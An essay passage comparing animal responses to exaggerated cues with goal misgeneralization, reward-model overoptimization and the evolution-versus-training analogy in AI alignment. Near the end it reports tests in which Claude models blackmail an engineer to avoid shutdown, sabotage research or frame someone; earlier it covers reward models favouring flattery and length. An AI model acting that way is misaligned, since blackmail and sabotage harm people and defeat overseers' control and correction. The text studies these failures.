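An apparent preference for shape could therefore come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Agents trained the same way but with different random seeds (which set the network's starting values and the particular mazes) developed different preferences. But an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line, so the channel doesn't explain everything. The experimenters had the same difficulty as people who paint dummy sticklebacks, since the feature they thought they were varying wasn't quite the one the subject was using.

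### When a proxy survives training

A proxy can survive if training seldom separates it from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, express this mathematically. Scale the agent's score in each level so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let *α* be the proportion of training levels in which following the proxy costs the agent something. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so

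average loss ≤ *α* × 1 + (1 − *α*) × 0 = *α*

Training rarely finds the best agent. If it stops within 0.02 of the best average score, and the proxy and the goal differ on only 1 per cent of levels, it may produce an agent that ignores the goal completely. It may also produce one that pursues the goal, so the argument shows only that the failure is possible.

In experiments on goal misgeneralization, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. After ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. When the cue was a dish under the cheese instead of the corner, separating the dish from the cheese in 1 per cent of the levels was enough to prevent the mouse from pursuing the dish.

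The proposed remedy is to keep training the agent on levels where it has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible score. If the mouse always runs to the corner, those are the levels with cheese somewhere else, so it meets more of them until it learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. Practical versions worked when levels that expose the wrong goal were too rare for ordinary training, but most failed when those levels became rare enough. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. It had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, and the agent seldom did well when chests were scarce. The method also requires someone who can build levels that expose the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

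Earlier training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape, or one and then another, and offered them pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, in about 90 per cent of new pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in the 2022 maze, so the maze agents' preference for colour would have been a poor guide to agents in general. Brown and Young's best model adds up a value for each feature, much as Tinbergen did for the grayling. However, they trained only one agent for each sequence of tasks, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much a second agent trained on the same sequence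 might have differed.

It is less clear how to prevent such failures in language models that carry out long tasks. Developers can reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics problems and doesn't show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

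### One peck, three descriptions

When a gull chick pecks at a painted stick with no parent nearby, it gets no food, but no other action would have got it any, so its regret is zero. To test for goal misgeneralization, an experimenter should hold the stick beside a parent that is ready to feed the chick, and see whether the chick turns away from the parent and pecks the stick vigorously and accurately.

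| What the chick is supposed to do | How it does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Peck red marks | Succeeds | No failure |
| Get fed by a parent | Pecks skilfully at something that can't feed it | Goal misgeneralization |
| Recognise the parent | Picks out the wrong object | Capability misgeneralization |

The chick makes exactly the same movements in all three rows. Only our description of its task has changed.

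The same thing happens with artificial systems. In 2018, researchers reported that a program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to label a photograph malignant if it contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest interpreting this as goal misgeneralization, because the program competently detects rulers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the same program to show how hard it is to tell goal misgeneralization from incompetence, since it is also accurate to say that a program that looks for rulers will be incompetent at finding tumours in more varied photographs.

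### Can anything settle the description?

We can infer from the history of selection what an animal should have pursued, but not what it did pursue. Pecking red marks helped a chick's ancestors only when it brought food, so the response exists because it got chicks fed by a parent, not because pecking red marks was useful in itself. This history plays the same part as the reward in CoinRun, where the program gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for the wall. Agents with the same reward can still pursue different things. The first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained all earned their reward for reaching the same yellow line, yet they came to prefer different things. History is also harder to read in an animal, because recognising the parent, pecking its bill and swallowing the food all helped the chick's ancestors survive, and there is no program that specifies which of these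 was the task.

We might look inside the animal instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent in which one learned part predicts the result of each action and another scores those results. If the chick were built like this, we could check whether it wrongly predicted food from the stick or scored pecking at stripes highly. The difference matters because better predictions would correct a false expectation of food, but a chick that valued stripes for their own sake would only get better at finding them.

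This is a good reason to care about mechanisms, but many systems don't divide so neatly. The CoinRun agent had separate parts for choosing actions and estimating future reward, but their outputs conflicted. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, while the agent ran straight through it. Some faults also involve both capabilities and goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then judge whether they can reach them. An error in this judgment is a failure of capability, but it also makes the agent more likely to pursue a bad target. A chick's failure to recognise its parent could be this kind of fault.

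The most practical guide to the goal of an animal or a program is its behaviour in many altered environments. The permeable wall test distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall" without anyone having to understand the network. With enough such tests, we can predict what a system will do next, which is most of what we want from a statement about its goal.

However, a test can distinguish only between descriptions that someone has thought of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to give the correct label or the label its human engineer would give, and nothing in training can show which until the engineer makes a mistake. Langosco and colleagues' calculation has a similar limit because it needs a list of possible goals. Such a list was available for their grid, where every goal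 was a square to reach, but nobody has one for a gull.

Nobody intended anything for a gull chick, so to apply the definitions of goal misgeneralization, we have to treat its target, a parent with food, as the intended goal. We can identify that target only from the chick's evolutionary history, and we find out what the chick pursues instead by observing it in altered environments. We need to know the mechanism mainly when two descriptions fit all the behaviour but call for different remedies. Even then, we have to choose how much of the task to include, and it is better to state that choice than to present the classification as a discovery about the animal.

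### Which animals stay competent?

If we judge by whether the animal pursues the right target, the imprinted chick is the best case. Spalding's chick kept leaving its mother for people, and other chicks, imprinted on a red cylinder, found their way round a barrier to reach it. The chicks were able to find and follow a companion, but they used this ability on the wrong object. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little retraining would make the animal follow its mother. The case is a little less secure under that definition, because a night under the hen did not change the behavior of Spalding's chick.

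The greylag goose that keeps drawing in her bill after the egg has gone does not meet the requirement, because she isn't skilfully bringing anything to the nest. Her movement resembles the memorised route on the grid, which worked only from its usual starting point. The chicks that chased a retreating food cup also fit capability misgeneralization better. They could run well and evidently wanted the food, but their way of approaching it no longer worked.

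An oystercatcher readily chooses a giant egg but can't sit on it properly, so whether it is competent depends on whether the task is choosing an egg or incubating one. A male jewel beetle also shows some skill in finding a bottle and mounting it as he would a female, but we would want to know whether he would pass over a real female to reach it.

Reed warblers feeding a cuckoo are not a case of goal misgeneralization, even though they are more competent than any of these and raise no young of their own. Cuckoos are not new to them, and where cuckoos are scarce, accepting every egg is the better rule. It does well on average in the conditions that shaped it, although it fails in some nests.

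The jackdaws that attacked Lorenz over a wet bathing suit also stayed competent in a new situation, but their mistake did them little harm. No jackdaw was in danger, and attacking took some effort and perhaps carried a small risk, so they would have been only slightly better off staying where they were. If the bathing suit had drawn them away from a companion that a real predator had caught, they would have been a much better example of goal misgeneralization.

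## Do trained networks respond to exaggerated cues as animals do?

Tinbergen and Perdeck found the striped rod by trying out models on gull chicks. With an artificial network, researchers can instead calculate how to change an image so that the network responds more strongly.

Researchers usually use gradient ascent to find an image that strongly activates a unit, a simple computing element in the network. They leave the network unchanged and start with an image of random noise. They use calculus to work out whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the unit's activity, and by how much. Then they change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat the process thousands of times.

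A hypothetical unit that responds to two neighbouring pixels shows why an image made by gradient ascent can produce more activity than any natural image. The unit's activity is 3*a* − 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the pixels' brightnesses, from 0 to 1. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are nearly equal, so the activity is close to *a* and never gets much above 1. Gradient ascent raises *a* to 1 and lowers *b* to 0, which brings the activity to 3. Both brightnesses occur in ordinary photographs, but the combination in neighbouring pixels is unnatural.

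A related method, which needs no calculus, generates images, measures how strongly each one excites the unit, and uses the results to produce images that excite it more. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), an image made this way drove one unit to an activity of 72.42, while the best of 1.4 million photographs drove it to 40.55. The paper calls any image that excites a unit more than every photograph does a "super stimulus".

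### A face that no brain has seen

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts from a video how active each part of the human cortex would be in a scanner. They used gradient ascent to search for a still image that would raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, above that of the rest of the cortex. Their best image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face scored 0.039, and random noise scored −0.020.

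The test used only a model, so the optimized image may exploit a peculiarity that the real brain region doesn't share. Finding out would require showing the image to people in a scanner. The factor of four is also unreliable because it depends on a single photograph. Zero on this scale means average activity, so a photograph that produced a slightly weaker response could have made the ratio ten or twenty.

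The optimized images contained eyes, noses and jaws, but the one with the highest predicted response was not the clearest face. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the search added a fine tinted texture that contributed to the response without making the image look more like a face.

### Elephant skin and green fields

Image classifiers, networks trained to name the object in a picture, can also depend on features that merely accompany the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time. The same kind of network chose the shape 81 per cent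 of the time after training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a guide.

Later work has weakened this result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on repainted images had.

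Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of feature at a time, as Tinbergen did with his dummies. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed each picture to reduce its texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them. People kept 76 per cent with the shuffled squares, and a ResNet-50 trained by newer methods kept 62 per cent. The older network therefore seems to have depended mostly on small pieces of shape. But the researchers found that the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the test may understate how much texture matters.

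The original pictures were also hard to interpret. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. When networks could use all their usual labels, they named the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent, so most of their answers were neither. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks favour texture over shape when the two conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. Some of the same doubts may apply to its pictures.

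The evidence about backgrounds is more consistent. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that programs which recognised cows in alpine pastures missed or misnamed them on beaches. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured such effects by comparing accuracy on objects against suitable and random backgrounds.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, increased the mismatch gradually by pasting objects onto less and less typical backgrounds. Accuracy fell in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the best and worst matches. When the object was erased from the picture, six representative models could still name it 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among a thousand labels. But the models still relied mainly on the object, since replacing its natural background with a neutral one lowered accuracy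 by only 12 to 16 points.

The effect also varies by object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, put 33 kinds of object into new settings and tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points, but the drop was almost zero for some kinds and more than 50 points for others. They traced only about 9 per cent of its errors on ordinary test photographs to the background.

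A classifier that misses a cow on a beach resembles Lorenz's hen, which ignored a struggling chick under a glass dome because she couldn't hear it. Both miss a target that is present because a usual cue is absent. These failures aren't supernormal responses. To show one, the classifier would have to be more confident about a cow in an exaggerated pasture than about one in a real field.

### How a score rises while quality falls

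A closer parallel to the giant egg comes from reward models, networks trained to predict human approval. People compare pairs of answers written by a language model, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then use these scores in place of human judgments, either to pick the highest-scoring of many generated answers (best-of-*n* sampling) or to train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score higher.

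Suppose that an answer's quality depends only on its length, and that people have compared only answers of 100 to 200 words. Within that range longer answers are better, so the reward model learns a straight line. (The numbers are invented.)

| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 9 | 11 |
| 400 | 8 | 14 |
| 500 | 5 | 17 |
| 600 | 0 | 20 |

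The reward model ranks every pair in its training data correctly. Optimization first lengthens the answers from 100 words to 300, and their quality improves. Beyond 300 words, the score keeps rising while the quality falls. The 600-word answer is the worst in the table and has the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and scored them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

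For best-of-*n* sampling, the change in the gold score followed

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. More exactly, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly further optimization counts against it. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of about 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. (I.e. all that extra searching does harm.) Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *β* log *d* replaces *βd*. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so quality held up better.

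Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. With ordinary random errors, this would normally make the real gain in quality smaller than the apparent one, but quality would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. They give length as an illustration, but they did not measure which features were responsible.

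*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found the same effect with human judges. Light optimization against a reward model improved summaries of online posts, but as optimization grew stronger, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

More data helps, but slowly. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 41 per cent. Not every imperfect reward model leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that overrates every answer by the same amount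 still ranks them all correctly.

### Length, flattery and confidence

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested which cues reward models respond to by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. Across all the features, they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases. They disagreed most often about vagueness and jargon, more than half the time. They mostly agreed with people about lists, so that preference is hardly a mistake. Reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, which was about 50 per cent of the time, whereas general language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

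A preference for length can also reverse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The direction of the preference in ten Cate and Verzijden's zebra finches also depended on what the birds had learned from. All five models also tended to agree with users, favouring a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Their preference for the writing styles of particular language models was much weaker, with average correlations of about 0.1.

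Reducing one cue can lead a language model to exaggerate another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length during training. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When training did not include the penalty, confidence and accuracy hardly changed. If several cues add to the score, a model can make up for less of one with more of another, much as a cuckoo chick makes up for having only one mouth by calling rapidly.

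### Shared mechanism or resemblance?

| Stimulus and system | Is it further along a natural dimension? | Does it look like the target to people? | Does the system seek it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant egg, gull | Yes, size | Yes | The gull chooses it when it sees it |
| Striped rod, gull chick | Partly, in length, thinness and redness | No | The chick pecks when shown it |
| Optimized image, network unit | Usually not | Sometimes, in part | No, the researcher searches for it |
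| Misleading texture or background, classifier | No, the cue has its ordinary strength | No | No, it only labels the picture |
| Long or flattering answer, reward model | Yes | Often, at first glance | No, but training makes the language model produce it |

The preference for long answers is the most likely to share a mechanism with the preference for giant eggs. In the invented example, "longer is better" and "longer is better up to 300 words" rank every training pair identically, so training can't favour the second rule. Staddon made the same argument about gulls that never meet oversized eggs. In both cases, the response continues beyond the range in which mistakes had consequences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) adds some support, reporting that among language models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward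 model, smaller ones extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

Optimized images share this mechanism only loosely. Training included no such images, so it never corrected the network's response to them, but the search that produces them can change thousands of pixels in combinations that don't correspond to any natural dimension. The striped rod is a better comparison than the egg because it also looks little like its target. However, the rod differs from a bill in a few features that an experimenter can test separately. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) proposes that artists carry out a similar search when they create images that strongly stimulate human vision, but the images it presents can't show that the two processes work alike.

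Classifiers that depend on texture or background resemble animals that respond to sign stimuli, but they don't extrapolate from a cue. They also can't act to reach grass, whereas the agents that ran past the coin did act to reach something. A reward model doesn't act either. It is more like a female bird that prefers longer tails, and the language model is like the males.

Flattery is harder to classify because a reward model may favour fawning answers either by extrapolating from mildly agreeable ones or because it learned from people who liked being flattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but this training should weaken the preference under either explanation. A better test would train one reward model only on mildly agreeable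 answers and another on the full range, with people judging both sets. If extrapolation is the cause, only the first model should favour fawning answers more than its judges do.

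## How far does the analogy between natural selection and gradient training hold?

A gull that rolls a giant egg into its nest and a reward model that overrates a 600-word answer may err for the same reason, because neither was corrected for preferring an egg that was too big or an answer that was too long. Some people who worry about advanced AI generalise from cases like these to training as a whole. Natural selection kept whatever left descendants in past conditions, and so gave animals drives towards things that merely correlated with leaving descendants. Gradient training keeps whatever scored well in past conditions, so it could give models drives towards things that merely correlated with scoring well.

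The strongest form of the argument doesn't depend on the details of genes or networks. If two versions of a system behave identically in every situation that comes up during selection or training, they get the same score, so an optimizer that relies on the score can't favour either. If one version pursues the target and the other pursues a cue, we may get either one, and we won't find out which until a situation arises where following the cue no longer leads to the target.

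Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but it would get the same reward by looking for red things. If the doors later turn blue and other red objects appear, it may go to the doors or to the red objects. The paper is mainly about trained systems that search through possible plans for one that scores well on their own objective. Its example from nature is humans. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people seldom care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

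In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that they don't expect this analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it to explain their concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such a mismatch can happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy much more heavily in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet, energy-rich food, and people with that liking later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such tastes would have been very hard to predict from the fact that selection favours reproduction. They expect a trained AI's goals to be just as hard to predict and just as far from what its makers wanted.

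Kaj Sotala, who has written several critiques of the analogy, separates two claims that people base on human evolution: that a system's behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what its training rewarded, and that by default it will end up catastrophically far away. The human case supports the first claim about as well as a single case can, but it supports the second much less. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and a fictional optimist, the pessimist keeps returning to humans because they are the only known case of an optimizer producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study the case closely, but we can't learn from it how often such a process goes wrong.

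### How the two processes differ

Gradient training changes the network that produces the behaviour, whereas selection changes which genes are common, and genes affect behaviour only through a body that grows and learns. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, one of the analogy's main critics, strongly emphasizes this difference. A developer can train a network in one environment and test the same network in another, but a person born in a modern city never learned in the ancestral environment. That person inherits old genes and learns in the city from the start. This difference weakens the analogy wherever learning contributes much to the behaviour, but it matters less for responses that appear without any training on the cue.

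The two processes also get very different amounts of information. In gradient training, every parameter *θᵢ* changes by

change in *θᵢ* = −*η* × ∂*L*/∂*θᵢ*

where *L* is the measured error, *η* sets the size of the step, and ∂*L*/∂*θᵢ* is how fast the error grows as that parameter increases. A network with a million parameters gets a million such corrections from one batch of examples, for roughly the cost of running it a few times. An animal's life yields something closer to a single number, its count of surviving offspring, and much of that number is luck.

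Selection does tend to move in a similar direction. If a trait varies around its average in a bell-shaped curve with variance *σ*², and offspring inherit it exactly, one round of selection moves the average by

change in average = *σ*² × slope of log(mean fitness)

So a population also climbs a slope, but with much more noise, which limits what selection can correct. Chance swamps any advantage smaller than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding animals. Suppose a cue misleads one gull in a thousand and reduces each misled gull's offspring by 1 per cent. The average disadvantage is 0.001 per cent. In a population of 10,000 the limit is about 0.005 per cent, so selection would do almost nothing to correct the mistake. A developer who noticed an equally rare error could add a thousand examples of it to the training data. On this count, trained networks should keep fewer crude proxies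 than animals do.

In the maze with only red doors, though, an agent that pursues doors and one that pursues red things earn the same reward every time, however precisely the developer measures it. Training also becomes more like selection when developers score only the end of a long task. Every parameter still gets a correction, but the score doesn't indicate which of several hundred steps produced it.

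A genome also holds little information compared with the brain it helps to build. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which could store at most 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly a thousand connections each, or about 14,000 connections for every bit in the genome. Six billion bits are plenty to specify a simple detector of red patches or of heads and necks, but far too few to specify every connection in a brain, whereas gradient training can set each connection in a network separately.

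Alex Turner, another AI researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from this kind of limit in 2022. Genes can build detectors close to the senses and tie rewards to them. But a person's concept of their own family, for example, forms during life, in circuits that differ from one brain to the next. Turner argued that genes therefore can't attach desires to most learned concepts, because those concepts have no fixed location in the brain.

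One reply is that an inborn detector can steer learning towards the right concept without locating it in advance. Chicks seem to do roughly this when their inborn attraction to heads and necks keeps them near the hen they then learn to recognise. This fits Turner's division between what is inborn and what is learned, and shows how the two can work together.

If Turner is right, we can infer little about training from selection's failure to give us a desire for genetic fitness, because no animal had a concept of genetic fitness that selection could attach a desire to. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about honesty before its developers train it to be honest, and they can adjust how that concept affects its behaviour. The comparison with selection would then be too pessimistic for language models, though fairer for an agent that learns from scratch, such as the one in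 CoinRun, which may have learned to run right before it could recognise a coin. Even a model with a suitable concept may not learn to act on it, because training tends to find simple functions that fit the data, even though a network can represent fine distinctions.

Developers also choose the training data. A developer who thinks of blue doors can add some to the data, whereas jewel beetles evolved without exposure to beer bottles. This difference is central to the optimist's case in *The Standard Analogy*. The optimist argues that humans ended up with odd drives because selection acted only on reproductive success, however it was achieved, while developers can supply billions of examples of exactly what they want.

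Selective breeding falls somewhere between natural selection and gradient training, because people choose what to select for but still have to work through genes. The optimist cites loyal dogs, and the pessimist cites chickens. When breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. The selection rewarded hens for laying more than their neighbours, and these hens did. Breeders can avoid the problem by selecting whole coops, but only once they have noticed it. Similarly, choosing the training data helps developers much more with failures they foresee or discover than with the rest.

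Part of the disagreement is really about how exact the result has to be. The pessimist suggests that a good future might require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. If so, only about one possible set of goals in 10³⁰ would do, and making success a million times more likely would hardly matter. The optimist thinks that the target may be much larger than that. Neither offers a way to measure it. (A gull chick's target is evidently quite large, since a chick that pecks at any dark patch on a bill still gets fed.)

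### Comparing training with a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, argued in 2021 that training is better compared to learning within an animal's lifetime than to natural selection. Researchers write a learning algorithm and then run it. In animals, selection did something like the writing, and the algorithm runs during each individual's life. On this view, an inborn cue detector corresponds to a reward signal, and the learning that follows corresponds to training.

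| In biology | If selection is like training | If a lifetime is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient training | Researchers designing the system |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The code for the learning rule and reward |
| Inborn cue detector | A learned response to a proxy | Part of the reward signal |
| Learning during life | Whatever the network does with its input | Gradient training |
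| A harmful response to a cue | Goal misgeneralization | A badly chosen reward or poor training data |

Pope uses the second mapping to reject a favourite example of the analogy's defenders. People like ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered, and the defenders treat this as a drive that has misgeneralized. Pope replies that a person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again. Reward is working normally, and anyone who saw which actions were rewarded could have predicted the result. The equivalent in an AI would be bad behaviour that was rewarded during training. Pope thinks this is much less worrying than an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

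Defenders answer that this moves the mistake without getting rid of it. The reward for sweetness and fat was a proxy for nourishment, and developers can also build rewards that are proxies for what they want, such as reward models that overrate long answers. But the mistake's new location affects how it can be fixed. Developers can inspect a reward, test it on unusual cases and change it, and they can intervene as often as they like during training. Selection could not intervene during a person's life, even as the brain went through billions of small adjustments.

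Another answer applies the first mapping to language models. A model's long initial training on text then corresponds to its evolutionary history, and reading a prompt corresponds to a lifetime. The comparison has some merit because a model can pick up a new task from its prompt. But it is imperfect because the model's parameters stay the same while it reads, and the model normally keeps nothing from the conversation unless a developer provides a way to store it.

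Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a goal that selection trains animals to pursue. What selection favours depends on circumstances. Making a toxin helps some bacteria in one setting and harms them in another. Reed warblers do better to reject odd eggs where cuckoos are common and to accept them where cuckoos are rare. A program learning Go, by contrast, is rewarded for winning throughout training. If selection never trained people towards one objective, their failure to pursue it is poor evidence that training can't instil an objective.

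The optimist in the dialogue adds that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, selection bred people to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease, and most people do want these things.

The usual reply is that the argument doesn't require a single objective, only a drive that once had a useful effect and has since lost it. Abstract drives may be especially likely to produce new behaviour, because they leave the choice of action to the person. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, and in the twentieth century they helped lead people to eradicate smallpox, which no earlier generation could have tried. Sotala accepts that behaviour can change this much but points out that ancient people would have understood the aim and probably approved of it. New behaviour that serves familiar values is not obviously the disaster that the stronger claim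 predicts.

### Do gulls fit better than people?

Most of the human examples involve learning, culture and planning, so what selection contributed is open to dispute. A gull chick's first peck involves much less of these. The chick has not yet been fed from a bill, so nothing in its life has rewarded it for pecking at stripes or red patches. Pope's objection to the ice-cream example therefore doesn't apply here. We also don't have to treat fitness as a goal to describe the case, because the target is a parent with food.

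Pope has also written that selecting directly among rules for behaviour would be a rough form of gradient descent. A gull hatchling's pecking is closer to a directly selected rule than any human taste is. The match is imperfect because genes affect the chick's eye and brain only through growth, and one mutation can alter many things at once. Still, on this point the gull supports the analogy better than the example its defenders usually choose.

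The brooding gull is also a good example, because Staddon's explanation of why gulls accept giant eggs relies on the same kind of tie as the strongest form of the argument.

Sticklebacks are a less secure example. An unlearned response to red would fit the first mapping well, but the evidence that it is unlearned comes from one fish. Rowland's results also cast doubt on whether males reliably attack red, so we can't say that selection gave them a drive to attack a proxy.

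The animals that fit the first mapping best are also the least like the systems that worry people. Hubinger and colleagues contrast humans with organisms that merely carry out heuristics. Their example of an object that has been optimized but does not itself optimize is a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. Similarly, a gull chick pecks at a striped rod but does not try to build a better one. Gulls are therefore good evidence that an optimizer can install a response to a proxy, but poor evidence that it will produce a capable planner that pursues a proxy by new means.

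The imprinted chick is more capable, and it fits the second mapping better. Byrnes has used imprinting as an example of how a crude inborn signal can train a learned concept. The chick's attraction to conspicuous objects, and later to heads and necks, corresponds to the reward, and its first days after hatching correspond to training, so a chick that follows a red box has learned normally from bad training data.

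The error can still do harm, because it can outlast the conditions that produced it. Spalding's chick kept preferring people to its mother, despite the inborn appeal of her head and neck. People also have heads and necks, so the inborn preference may have helped attach the chick to them. The chick's persistence resembles that of a network that keeps what it learned even though different behaviour would now earn more of the original reward. The same species can therefore illustrate either mapping, depending on whether we consider pecking or following.

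### What alignment training does to current models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the training and see what carries over. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at the AI company Anthropic with older versions of its Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In one test, a model working through a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. The researchers measure how often the model blackmails the engineer. Other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

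The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in all of which the assistant behaved properly. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent, even though the assistant made the same choices in both sets.

A larger set of these scenarios, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. But the training didn't carry over well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this type, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

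Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked better. The model only gives advice there, whereas in the tests it has to act. Even so, 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as the 85 million tokens of scenarios had, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

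The results of the scenario training largely fit the analogy. Good behaviour in one kind of situation is consistent with many rules, including "behave well when the situation looks like this", and a model may learn a narrow one. This is an interpretation, since nobody has shown which features Sonnet 4.5 was responding to. The advice training is evidence against the analogy. There, gradient training produced something that carried over from what the model said to what it did because people chose different data, and natural selection has no equivalent of explaining to an animal why its goal matters.

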